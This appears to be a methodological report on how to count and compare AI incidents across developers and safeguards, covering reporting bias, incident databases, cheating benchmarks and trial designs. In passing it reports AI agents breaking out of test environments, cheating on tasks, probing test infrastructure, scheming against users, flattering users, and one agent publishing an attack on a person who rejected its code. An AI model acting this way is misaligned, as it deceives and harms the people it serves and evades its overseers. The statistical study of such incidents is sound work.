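When OpenAI introduced its voluntary reporting framework on September 16, it published six reports. Comparing six with four gives p = 0.75. A month later the count was 19 and the difference was highly significant, although most of the 19 incidents had happened in May or June. The count rose because OpenAI had found and published more earlier incidents, not because its models had become more dangerous.

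### Rate, exposure and reporting

The number of incidents that reach a company's record depends on three things:

expected recorded incidents = incident rate × exposure × reporting probability

The number of recorded incidents is the number that occur multiplied by the share that are reported, so unequal reporting alone can make one company look worse than another. Suppose two companies are equally safe and equally busy. If a larger share of one company's incidents is reported, that company will tend to have more recorded incidents and look less safe.

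| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million agent tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Agent tasks | 25 million | 25 million |
| Incidents that happen | 25 | 25 |
| Reporting probability | 80% | 20% |
| Expected incidents on record | 20 | 5 |

With a fourfold difference in reporting, each recorded incident has an 80% chance of being X's. If the two companies have 23 recorded incidents in total, X will have at least 19 about half the time. We would expect a split like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic from two equally safe companies with this difference in reporting.

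The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 19 to 4 runs from about 1.6 to 19, so the difference is no longer significant if OpenAI's exposure multiplied by its reporting probability is only about 1.6 times Anthropic's. Neither company has published the figures needed to rule this out. For break-ins during tests, the relevant exposure would be the number of test runs in which a model could reach the internet, including runs in which nobody knew it could.

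Companies also report a larger share of incidents when they look harder for them. Forlini reports that the four cases OpenAI added in October all happened in June, and that OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. The company has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which will probably lengthen its list of reported incidents. A customer who chooses the developer with the shortest list may be choosing the one that looks least carefully.

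Epidemiologists compare two independent sources to estimate what fraction of cases are reported, a method called capture–recapture. Suppose a company's monitor finds 40 incidents and a separate audit finds 20, 10 of which the monitor had also found. The monitor caught half of the audit's incidents, so it probably caught about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 80. If both sources mainly find the most conspicuous incidents, they overlap more than independent sources would, and the estimated total is too low. Still, if two companies each commissioned such an audit, they could correct their counts for most of the difference in reporting.

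### What the public databases contain

Public databases seem to avoid this problem because no developer decides what goes into them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes how two of the best-known databases collect their entries. By May 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and everything else. It processes news in four-day windows, so it can count one event several times if articles about it appear further apart. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit articles and editors to check them. Of its 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named contributors. The companies that appear in it therefore depend heavily on what those contributors read.

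Both databases depend mainly on the news, and a harm has to pass six steps to reach them. Someone has to notice it, recognise that an AI system was involved, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. Modest differences at each step compound into a large one. If one company's incidents have a 90% chance of passing each step and another's have a 71% chance, the first company's incidents are about four times as likely to appear.

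Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is likely to be recorded. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, where nobody has the money to sue and no journalist takes an interest. A company that sells a popular chatbot in the United States will therefore tend to have more entries than one that sells credit-scoring software abroad, even if the second does more harm.

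Entries also differ greatly in size. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that news reports often group similar car crashes without enough detail to separate them. One entry covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could have treated the harm to each family as a separate incident, and it is unclear when the scandal began or ended. A ranking by number of entries would give the scandal the same weight as one offensive machine translation.

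### Estimating harm and exposure separately

*A pragmatic classification framework* proposes estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then comparing how fast each has grown.

The best evidence for either quantity is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. The next best is a combination of partial sources, followed by a range supplied by experts. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Under these rules, a comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent incidents would probably give no answer, because outsiders know so little about exposure.

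The paper's main example is about people in the United States who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. It estimates how many of these conversations each year included a reply that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some entries describe many conversations, so the estimate rose from two harmful conversations in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

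Two of the 12 entries account for nearly all of that increase. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. A company that publishes such a figure can add thousands more cases to its record than a competitor that doesn't.

The OECD monitor, by contrast, overcounted. It had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the risk, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

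The researchers therefore built their main estimate from other sources. They combined estimates of the number of chatbot users with OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then used OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold rise |
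| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold rise |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 44% fall |

Total harm rose while the rate fell, which the paper classifies as "mitigating", but this classification is far from certain. When the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, the probability was 59% for "mitigating" and about 10% for "escalating", which means a rising rate. In the remaining cases, the trends were too weak to classify.

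Even a precise version of this estimate couldn't rank companies, because the researchers took all their figures for how chatbots respond from OpenAI and applied them to every other company's chatbots. That may be a reasonable way to estimate a national trend, but it assumes that competitors' chatbots respond the same way ChatGPT does.

### Checking a database against mandatory reports

California requires companies to report every collision during autonomous testing, so driverless cars can be used to test how well a news-based database tracks real events. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic monitoring and defined six, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They then used each source separately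 to assign every month to a phase.

The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated (r = 0.12). Allowing for late news reports raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was still not significant. The database recorded no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision to the state every month.

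Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different things. The database's 75 incidents include crashes of Tesla cars that a human was supervising, and a few happened outside California. The database also never had more than four incidents in a month, which is very little information for choosing among six phases. But most AI companies have even fewer entries, and no mandatory record to check them against.

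Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can get more from the database than an algorithm can. By reading the reports, they identified when Waymo and then Cruise started having incidents in California, and when Cruise stopped. This was more a demonstration than a test, since they already knew the industry's history. They acknowledge that these events reflect changes in how much the cars drove, so the events don't show which company's cars were safer. Researchers could rank Waymo above Cruise in San Francisco only because they had both companies' mileage.

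### A fivefold rise in reported scheming

Social media can supply far more incidents than the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts in which an AI system appeared to pursue goals its user didn't want, or to hide what it was doing. They collected 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, and a second scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. After merging reports of the same event, they had 698 incidents scoring at least 5.

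The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase that is too large to be due to chance. The researchers also checked whether people were just talking about the subject more. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and the number with a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold.

If the reporting probability rose in line with the posts that passed the filter, exposure and the incident rate must explain the remaining 2.9-fold increase. Nobody knows how much the use of AI agents grew among people who post on X. If it nearly tripled in those five months, the incident rate stayed about the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the rise may reflect a greater tendency to scheme, more use of agents, or more people posting good evidence. The last is hard to exclude, because users who have seen other people's screenshots may learn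 what to capture.

The count also depends on how strictly incidents are scored. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly five, the minimum for inclusion, so slightly stricter scoring would have removed about three-quarters of them. The scoring model agreed well with people on a sample of 52 posts, but that is too few to show whether the model applies the same standard to all developers' products.

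Counting these incidents by developer would therefore be a poor way to rank companies. Programmers who use agents and post about them on X are far more likely to appear in the data than office workers whose employer forbids screenshots. The data are much better evidence that certain behaviour happens outside the laboratory. In one case, a volunteer rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. One authentic example shows that this can happen, no matter how many others went unreported.

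### Companies as trial units

Even if researchers knew each company's true incident rate, they would still find it hard to show that a company-wide practice, such as independent review before release, makes companies safer. Each company counts as one trial, and only a handful of companies develop the most capable models.

If three of six companies use a safety practice, there are 20 possible sets of three companies that could have the lowest incident rates. If the practice made no difference and companies had adopted it at random, the three users would have the lowest rates one time in 20 and the highest rates equally often. So even if every user has a lower rate than every non-user, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

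| Companies with and without the practice | Possible groupings | Two-sided p for a perfect split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 6 | 28 | 0.07 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

A comparison of four companies that use a practice with four that don't can give a significant result, but only if every company with the practice has a lower incident rate than every company without it. If the worst company with the practice has a slightly higher rate than the best company without it, the p-value rises to 0.06.

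A perfect split is likely only if the practice has a very large effect. Suppose about two-thirds of companies have incident rates within a factor of two of their group's typical rate. The practice would then have to reduce the incident rate about 7.5-fold for an 80% chance of a perfect split between four users and four non-users. More conversations at each company would not help, because the companies' underlying rates differ.

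These p-values are also valid only if chance decided which companies adopted the practice. Companies actually choose whether to adopt it, for reasons that also affect their incidents, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Model capability is a confounder. A model needs considerable skill to break out of a test environment, so a developer of weak models may have a clean record with hardly any safeguards. Developers of the strongest models have more reason to adopt safeguards and more incidents to report, so the safeguards could appear to cause the incidents.

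The incidents a company has also depend on its customers. A company whose agents write code will have more deleted databases, while one that runs a companion chatbot is more likely to face cases of self-harm. Statisticians usually adjust for such differences, but eight companies provide little data for doing so. A simple model that adjusts for capability, customers and exposure has to estimate five quantities from eight observations.

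Companies also change several things at once. After this year's incidents, OpenAI said it had strengthened its security controls, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its alignment grading and extended its monitoring. If its agents break into fewer systems next year, the block on internet access could explain the whole drop, so nobody could tell from the incident count whether the better grading had helped.

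### What before-and-after data add

A company that adopts a practice can compare its own incident rates before and after. This removes the effect of anything about the company that stays the same, such as its type of customer or the probability that it records an incident. If it records 30% of its incidents in both periods, the ratio of the recorded rates is still right on average.

OpenAI's record shows how easily that assumption can fail. The company changed its monitoring along with its safeguards, so it may record a larger share of incidents from now on, which would make it look less safe. Delays in discovery have the opposite effect. Three of the four June cases were not discovered until August or September, so the most recent months will look safer than they were. An analyst could partly correct for these delays by counting, in both periods, only incidents that the company discovered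 within a fixed time, such as 90 days.

Companies also tend to adopt new safeguards after an unusually bad period. If the period was bad partly by chance, the number of incidents will probably fall afterwards even if the safeguards do nothing. A long record from before the change makes this effect easier to detect.

Comparing changes in incidents at two companies helps separate the effect of a practice from industry-wide trends. Suppose a company's incidents fall from 40 to 20 after it adopts a practice, while incidents at a similar company without it fall from 40 to 30. If exposure and reporting stayed the same, the practice is associated with a rate ratio of (20/40)/(30/40), or 0.67.

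The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.33 to 1.4, so 130 incidents are not enough to show an improvement. Chance variation in each of the four counts adds to the uncertainty. The interval also does not account for other changes at only one of the two companies, such as the release of a more capable model. Each company provides only one before-and-after comparison. If six companies adopted the practice at different times and all six improved, the two-sided p-value would be 0.03, but companies without the practice might have improved just as much.

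### Giving every model the same test

An outside tester can remove the reporting problem by giving every company's models the same tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios, which are set in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in shared storage and deletes a large file that another team is still using.

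Gray Swan sets the exposure, defines cheating the same way for everyone and publishes every result, so a developer can't improve its position by looking less carefully for cheating.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

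OpenAI has both the lowest cheating rate in this test and the longer of the two lists of published incidents. These findings are compatible, because most of the incidents happened months before these models came out, and the test covers cheating in 25 set scenarios. But ranking developers by their incident lists would have led to a very different conclusion from the test.

The differences near the top of the ranking are less certain than they look. Each score averages 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a score of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore come almost entirely from a single scenario, and a different choice of scenarios could reverse their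 order. The gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much more certain, because it requires them to behave differently in at least 14 scenarios.

The gap between the two Google models is the clearest sign that the test compares models rather than practices, since one cheats almost eight times as often as the other. A company-wide rule can't explain this unless Google changed the rule between the two models. The models could also differ in size, training data and how training rewarded them, and the scores don't show which of these matters. As with attack success rates, a low score is only as meaningful as the scenarios used in the test.

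Testing a safety practice requires changing the practice while keeping the model the same. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested an instruction not to cheat by giving 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three conditions: no instruction, a plain instruction, and a stricter instruction that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no instruction to 8.5% with the stricter instruction.

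Each model was compared with itself across conditions, so differences in capability between companies can't explain the fall in cheating. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. Ranking the 22 models under only one of the three conditions would not have shown these changes.

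## Which study designs need fewer incidents?

Kouremetis could measure the effect of an instruction because every model attempted the same tasks with and without it. A company comparing two safeguards can use similar controls. Assigning users at random makes the comparison fairer, but detecting a halved incident rate still takes about 70 incidents. Replaying the same inputs, stopping early or counting a more frequent event can lower that number, though each relies on assumptions that may not hold.

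### Assigning users at random

Randomly assigning users to safeguard A or B gives the two groups, on average, the same habits, share of attackers and reporting probability. They also use the model during the same weeks, so a surge of attacks hits both. This removes the differences in exposure, reporting and time that make companies hard to compare. But incident counts still vary by chance as much as before, so telling the safeguards apart requires just as many incidents.

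Reporting can still differ if the safeguard affects which incidents staff find. If B writes a log entry whenever it is unsure and A doesn't, staff will find more of B's incidents. The company should use the same monitor for both groups. If it is comparing two monitoring schemes, it needs a separate audit to count the incidents.

The company should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to A or B, because someone whose attack fails under B could otherwise start a new conversation and get A. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps users in the same group when they return, even when a service handles hundreds of thousands of requests a second.

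Attackers can get around this by opening new accounts. Suppose 100 attackers each open accounts until an attack works, A never stops an attempt, and B stops half of them. All 100 attackers will succeed, as they would if every user had B. But about 67 will succeed under A and 33 under B, so B will seem to halve the danger. To detect this error, the company would have to check whether the total number of successful attackers falls as it moves more users to B.

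Attacks also spill over from one group to the other. If someone in A's group posts a successful attack online and people in B's group copy it, B's record will be worse than if nobody had A. A common remedy is to assign each cluster of connected users to the same group. Fatemi and Zheleva (2020), in *Minimizing Interference and Selection Bias in Network Experiment Design*, show that this can leave the two groups with different kinds of users, and they match similar clusters to reduce the problem.

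For business customers, the natural cluster is everyone who works for the same customer. If one customer has a third of all incidents, whichever safeguard it gets will look worse. The company can pair customers of similar size and randomly assign the safeguards within each pair, but each customer then counts as roughly one trial unit.

Random assignment also means that some users get the worse safeguard. If B halves the incident rate and the trial ends after 70 incidents, about 47 will have occurred in A's group and 23 in B's. Giving everyone B would have prevented about 24 of those incidents, and giving everyone A would have caused about 24 more. Random assignment is easiest to defend when everyone already had A and nobody knows whether B is better. It is very hard to defend when the company has good reason to trust B, or when a single incident could kill many people.

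For such harms, the company can run B silently on traffic that A protects, which engineers call a shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues did this with a later version of Anthropic's safeguard and found that it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Nobody loses protection, and reviewers can read the conversations on which A and B disagree. But B never blocks anything, so the company doesn't learn how attackers would respond to it.

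### Few developers have published such trials

AI developers have published very few randomised comparisons of safeguards. One of the closest examples comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two advertisement-checking systems based on the same model by sending a small part of live traffic to the new one. The rate of violations that got through fell from 1.42% to 0.92%. Detecting a fall of that size with 80% power takes about 7,300 expert-checked advertisements in each group, including about 170 violations across both groups. The total needed is higher if one group is much smaller than the other.

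A trial of the mental health chatbot Woebot was far too small to compare rare harms. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) reports that 81 adults got a version with generative AI and 79 got a rule-based version. Neither group had a serious adverse event, and none of the 2,207 generated replies broke the chatbot's safety rules.

If those replies were independent, the failure rate would be below 0.14% with 95% confidence. But the replies came from at most 81 people, and up to 3.6% of similar users could still encounter a failure. The trial also excluded people for whom a failure could be most dangerous, those who had a suicide plan or had attempted suicide in the past year. The researchers called the trial exploratory and hadn't chosen its size to support a statistical comparison.

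*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) urges researchers to run preregistered, adequately powered comparisons of safety interventions, which suggests that such comparisons are still uncommon. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets standards for randomised trials that measure how AI affects human performance, not for trials that compare safety practices.

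### Counting only the disagreements

In a paired replay, the company runs both safeguards on the same inputs. Inputs on which both succeed or both fail don't show which safeguard is better. McNemar's test drops them and treats each remaining input as a coin toss, just as the conditional test treats incidents. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains that pairing gives more power because it controls for each item's difficulty.

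Let b be the number of inputs on which only A fails, and c the number on which only B fails. When there are many disagreements, a common approximation, used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With few disagreements, the exact coin-toss calculation is better.

The amount of data that pairing saves depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same prompts. In this example, safeguard A fails on 1% of prompts and safeguard B on 0.5%, and the company wants 80% power.

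| Overlap between failures | Only A fails, per 10,000 prompts | Only B fails | Both fail | Disagreements needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 99.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 | about 70 | 4,700 |
| B shares most of its failures with A | 60 | 10 | 40 | about 16 | 2,300 |
| B shares all of its failures with A | 50 | 0 | 50 | about 8 | 1,600 |

Pairing doesn't reduce the amount of data needed if the two safeguards never fail on the same prompts. In the second row, pairing halves the number of prompts each safeguard has to process, and the test needs about 35 failures in total instead of 70. Pairing should therefore help most when B is a modified version of A, since the two will probably share many weaknesses.

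A paired test still needs enough disagreements. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a test of an external safeguard on Claude Haiku 4.5. Compared with the model alone, the safeguard fixed three items and broke two (p = 1.0). Even if all five disagreements had been fixes, the result would not have been significant. The model alone already refused every harmful request in three of the test sets, which left the safeguard little to fix.

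Some disagreements are also just noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *SafeStart* (2026) tests a safeguard for models that run with part of their network switched off to save computation. To measure this noise, the researchers rerun the prompts in a different order and count how many verdicts change.

They also decide in advance that the safeguarded model's rate of harmful answers must be less than 3 percentage points above the original model's, with 95% confidence. That margin may suit attacks that often succeed, but it would allow a failure that occurs on 1% of prompts to become nearly four times as common.

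### What a replay misses

Old conversations can't show how people would respond to a new safeguard. An attacker whom B blocks might rephrase the request and succeed, but the replay contains only what the attacker tried against A. Williams and colleagues, who used replay to forecast misbehaviour, also warn that new abilities can change what users ask for. They add that a replay of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

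Agents pose another problem because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses that an agent's tools would return. An AI detector mistook the imitation for the real thing in 11.6% of cases when the second model had no extra help. When it had the original code, past tool responses and other aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Realistic replays of coding work therefore seem possible, at least for a company that keeps enough records.

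Replaying only past failures biases the comparison towards the new safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company added new safeguards and replayed a small set of tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

However, if A and B each catch a random 60% of bad actions and the company replays only those that A missed, B will catch 60% of them and look far better than A, although the two are equally good. A fairer test would run both safeguards again on a sample that includes actions A caught. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so the company needs to count the bad actions in the new runs.

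### Planned looks and early stopping

If a company compares two equally good safeguards and stops as soon as p falls below 5%, checking the data five times at even intervals raises the risk of a false positive to about 14%. Checking twenty times raises it to 25%, and checking every day for 100 days raises it to about 37%.

A sequential trial avoids this by dividing the 5% risk among checks planned in advance. For example, the company could check its results after 14, 29, 43, 58 and 72 incidents. The O'Brien–Fleming plan, which is common in medicine, requires very strong evidence at the early checks and only slightly stronger evidence than usual at the last. The p-value must be below about 0.001 at the second check and 0.04 at the last. After 29 incidents, the company could declare B better only if B had five or fewer of them.

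If B halves the incident rate, this plan takes about 57 incidents on average instead of 70, which is 18% fewer, and never more than 72. If B cuts the rate by three-quarters, the average falls to about 37. However, a trial that stops early tends to exaggerate the benefit, because it is more likely to stop when chance has made B look better than it is. E-values allow a company to check the results at any time, but usually require more data.

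Vaccine safety researchers have used sequential tests for two decades. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health care organisations, added them to its monitoring in 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. The method, rapid cycle analysis, compares how well a raised risk and a normal risk explain the cases so far, and triggers an alarm when the evidence for a raised risk passes a threshold set for the whole monitoring period.

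*Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that the researchers use up the permitted risk of a false positive gradually, as they collect information. It recommends following an alarm with a larger study, because early data usually allow only limited control of confounding. A company could monitor a new safeguard this way to find out quickly whether it makes things worse.

Frequent checks don't correct for changes in reporting. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that in an early trial of the method, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what researchers expected from earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had changed substantially over time, most likely because data collection had improved. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* also relies on earlier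 background rates. Randomly assigned groups would avoid this weakness.

*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that these plans usually assume that data from earlier checks won't change. AI incident records often change because of late discoveries, so a company may have to delay each check and wait longer for an answer.

### Counting a more frequent event

A surrogate outcome is a frequent event that researchers measure in place of the rare one that matters. If moderate-severity alerts are 100 times as common as incidents, a comparison based on alerts needs a hundredth as much exposure. For harms that happen once in a billion conversations, that would cut the time needed to detect a halving of the rate from 13 years to about seven weeks.

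This works only if the safeguard's effect on alerts predicts its effect on incidents. It isn't enough that weeks with more alerts also have more incidents. DeMets says in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate must both predict the clinical outcome and capture all the treatment's effects on that outcome.

In the following example, safeguard B stops most clumsy attacks but is worse than A against skilled ones. The figures are for 10 million conversations with each safeguard.

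| Attackers | Alerts, A | Alerts, B | Incidents, A | Incidents, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 990 | 198 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Skilled | 10 | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 213 | 10 | 12.4 |

Switching from A to B cuts alerts by 79% but raises incidents by 24%. After a million conversations with each safeguard, the company would have about 100 alerts under A and 21 under B, which looks like overwhelming evidence for B. Detecting the rise in incidents directly would take about 300 million conversations with each. If the company analysed alerts about skilled attacks separately, it would need fewer than 80 million.

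Doctors made the same mistake when they gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting this to prevent sudden death. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,498 patients to one of two such drugs or a placebo. It included only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate had already improved. The researchers stopped both drugs because too many patients taking them died. Healthy Skepticism reports that these patients were more than twice as likely to die as those on placebo. NIH, the US medical research agency, uses the trial as a warning about surrogates, while noting that they make trials faster and cheaper.

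Workplace safety researchers have long argued about a similar assumption. In the 1930s, Heinrich used insurance data to propose that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. According to *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle*, the idea behind this "accident triangle" is that minor and serious accidents have similar risk factors. If so, preventing minor accidents should also prevent serious ones.

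The ratio is uncertain. *Quality indicators for ICU* points out that people call it a law although it was only an estimate. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes a later version with 30 near misses for each major injury, where Heinrich had 300 accidents without injury. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites critics of the theory and a statistical study that supports it for workplace accidents.

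Even a stable ratio of minor to serious incidents wouldn't show whether a particular practice prevents the serious ones. Better gloves in a chemical plant could prevent hundreds of cut fingers without making an explosion any less likely. Near misses are more useful when they share a cause with the serious harm, as when a pressure valve sticks but comes loose in time to prevent an explosion.

OpenAI relied on a poor surrogate, user approval, when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company tested the update on a small group of users and measured things like thumbs-up ratings. The users seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered users and reinforced their negative emotions. Testing the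 update on more users would only have confirmed that people liked it.

A surrogate can also improve while behaviour stays the same. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a tool that warned them about problems such as flattery and overconfidence. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour. With so few users, the study could easily have missed a modest change.

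The best evidence for using alerts as a surrogate for incidents would come from earlier safeguard changes where the company measured the effects on both. Each change counts as one trial, and measuring its effect on incidents requires the incident data that the company lacks. In practice, the company can check whether alerts predict moderately severe incidents, but it has to assume that they also predict the worst ones.

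### Choosing a design

Companies can combine these designs, for example by replaying old inputs first and then running a randomised trial with planned looks. Company-wide practices are the hardest to test with any of them. A company could have product teams adopt a review rule in random order, but the trial would have only as many units as there are teams.

| Design | What it saves | What it assumes | Which practices it suits |
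|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No incidents, but it removes differences in exposure, reporting and time | Little spillover, and equal detection in both groups | Safeguards; monitoring schemes if a separate audit counts incidents; company-wide practices only if many teams can adopt them separately |
| Paired replay | Half the failures or more if the versions share most weaknesses, and nothing if they share none | Future inputs resemble old ones, and people don't react to the change | Safeguards and monitoring schemes |
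| Planned interim looks | About 18% of incidents on average for a halved rate, and more for a larger effect | The company keeps to the plan, and earlier data don't change | Safeguards and monitoring schemes; company-wide practices if enough separate teams take part |
| Surrogate outcome | Up to 99% of the exposure if the surrogate is 100 times as common | The effect on the frequent event predicts the effect on the rare one | Mainly safeguards; monitoring schemes change the number of alerts themselves, and for company-wide practices the assumption is hard to check |

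## How can evidence from several organisations be combined?

Even a well-designed trial can leave a company with too few incidents to tell two safeguards apart. If safeguard B halves the incident rate of safeguard A but the company has only seven incidents, a two-sided test has about a 6% chance of showing that B is better, because all seven would have to happen under A. Collecting 70 incidents would take the company ten times as long. But ten organisations that run the same comparison and have seven incidents each already have 70 between them, and pooling these raises that chance to about 80%.

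Combining evidence from several organisations works only if B has a similar effect at each one and they pool their comparisons rather than their raw counts.

### Better at both organisations, worse in total

In this invented example, two organisations use both safeguards, and A has the lower incident rate at each.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation 1 | 90 incidents in 9 million uses | 12 in 1 million | 1.2 |
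| Organisation 2 | 1 in 1 million | 11 in 9 million | 1.2 |
| Total | 91 in 10 million | 23 in 10 million | 0.25 |

The combined counts for A and B mostly reflect differences between the two organisations. Organisation 1 has about ten times as many incidents per use as organisation 2, whichever safeguard it runs, perhaps because attackers prefer its product or its staff find more of the incidents. It accounted for 90% of A's use but only 10% of B's. As a result, the totals make A look four times as dangerous as B, with a p-value below one in a billion. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

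Random assignment within each organisation doesn't prevent the problem, because one may give B a tenth of its traffic while the other gives it nine tenths. AI developers could easily produce data like these. For example, if the companies under the heaviest attack adopted a new safeguard first, it would look dangerous in the combined record. Comparing the totals would be fair if every organisation gave B the same share of its traffic.

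### Comparing first and combining afterwards

If B's share of the uses differs between organisations, an analyst can first compare safeguards A and B within each organisation. At organisation 1, B handled 10% of the uses, so it would have 10.2 of the 102 incidents if the safeguards were equally good. It had 12. At organisation 2, B handled 90% of the uses, so it would have 10.8 of the 12 incidents. It had 11. Altogether, B had 23 incidents when 21 were expected, so it did slightly worse than A.

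The Mantel–Haenszel method turns this into an estimate of the rate ratio:

rate ratio = Σ(b × T_A/T) / Σ(a × T_B/T)

Here a and b are an organisation's incidents under A and B, T_A and T_B are its uses of each, T is its total use, and Σ is the sum over all organisations. Organisation 1 contributes 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 to the top and 90 × 0.1 = 9 to the bottom. Organisation 2 contributes 1.1 to the top and 0.9 to the bottom. The ratio is 11.9/9.9, or 1.2, which matches the result at each organisation.

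The 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 2.1, so these 114 incidents don't show which safeguard is better. With an even split at each organisation, the same number of incidents would have given an interval of about 0.83 to 1.7. Organisations that plan to combine their results should therefore split their traffic as evenly as they safely can.

### Organisations with no incidents

An organisation with no incidents under either safeguard adds nothing to either sum. This is correct for a rate ratio, for the same reason that conversations without incidents don't affect the coin-toss test. In *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data*, Gronsbell, McCaw and colleagues (2025) use this argument to justify leaving out studies with no incidents in either group.

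The exposure of organisations with no incidents still matters for estimating how many incidents B would prevent. Suppose 100 organisations each have the same amount of use, and ten of them have 70 incidents between them while the other ninety have none. An analyst who has data only from those ten will estimate the rate ratio correctly but will overstate by a factor of ten how many incidents B prevents per million uses.

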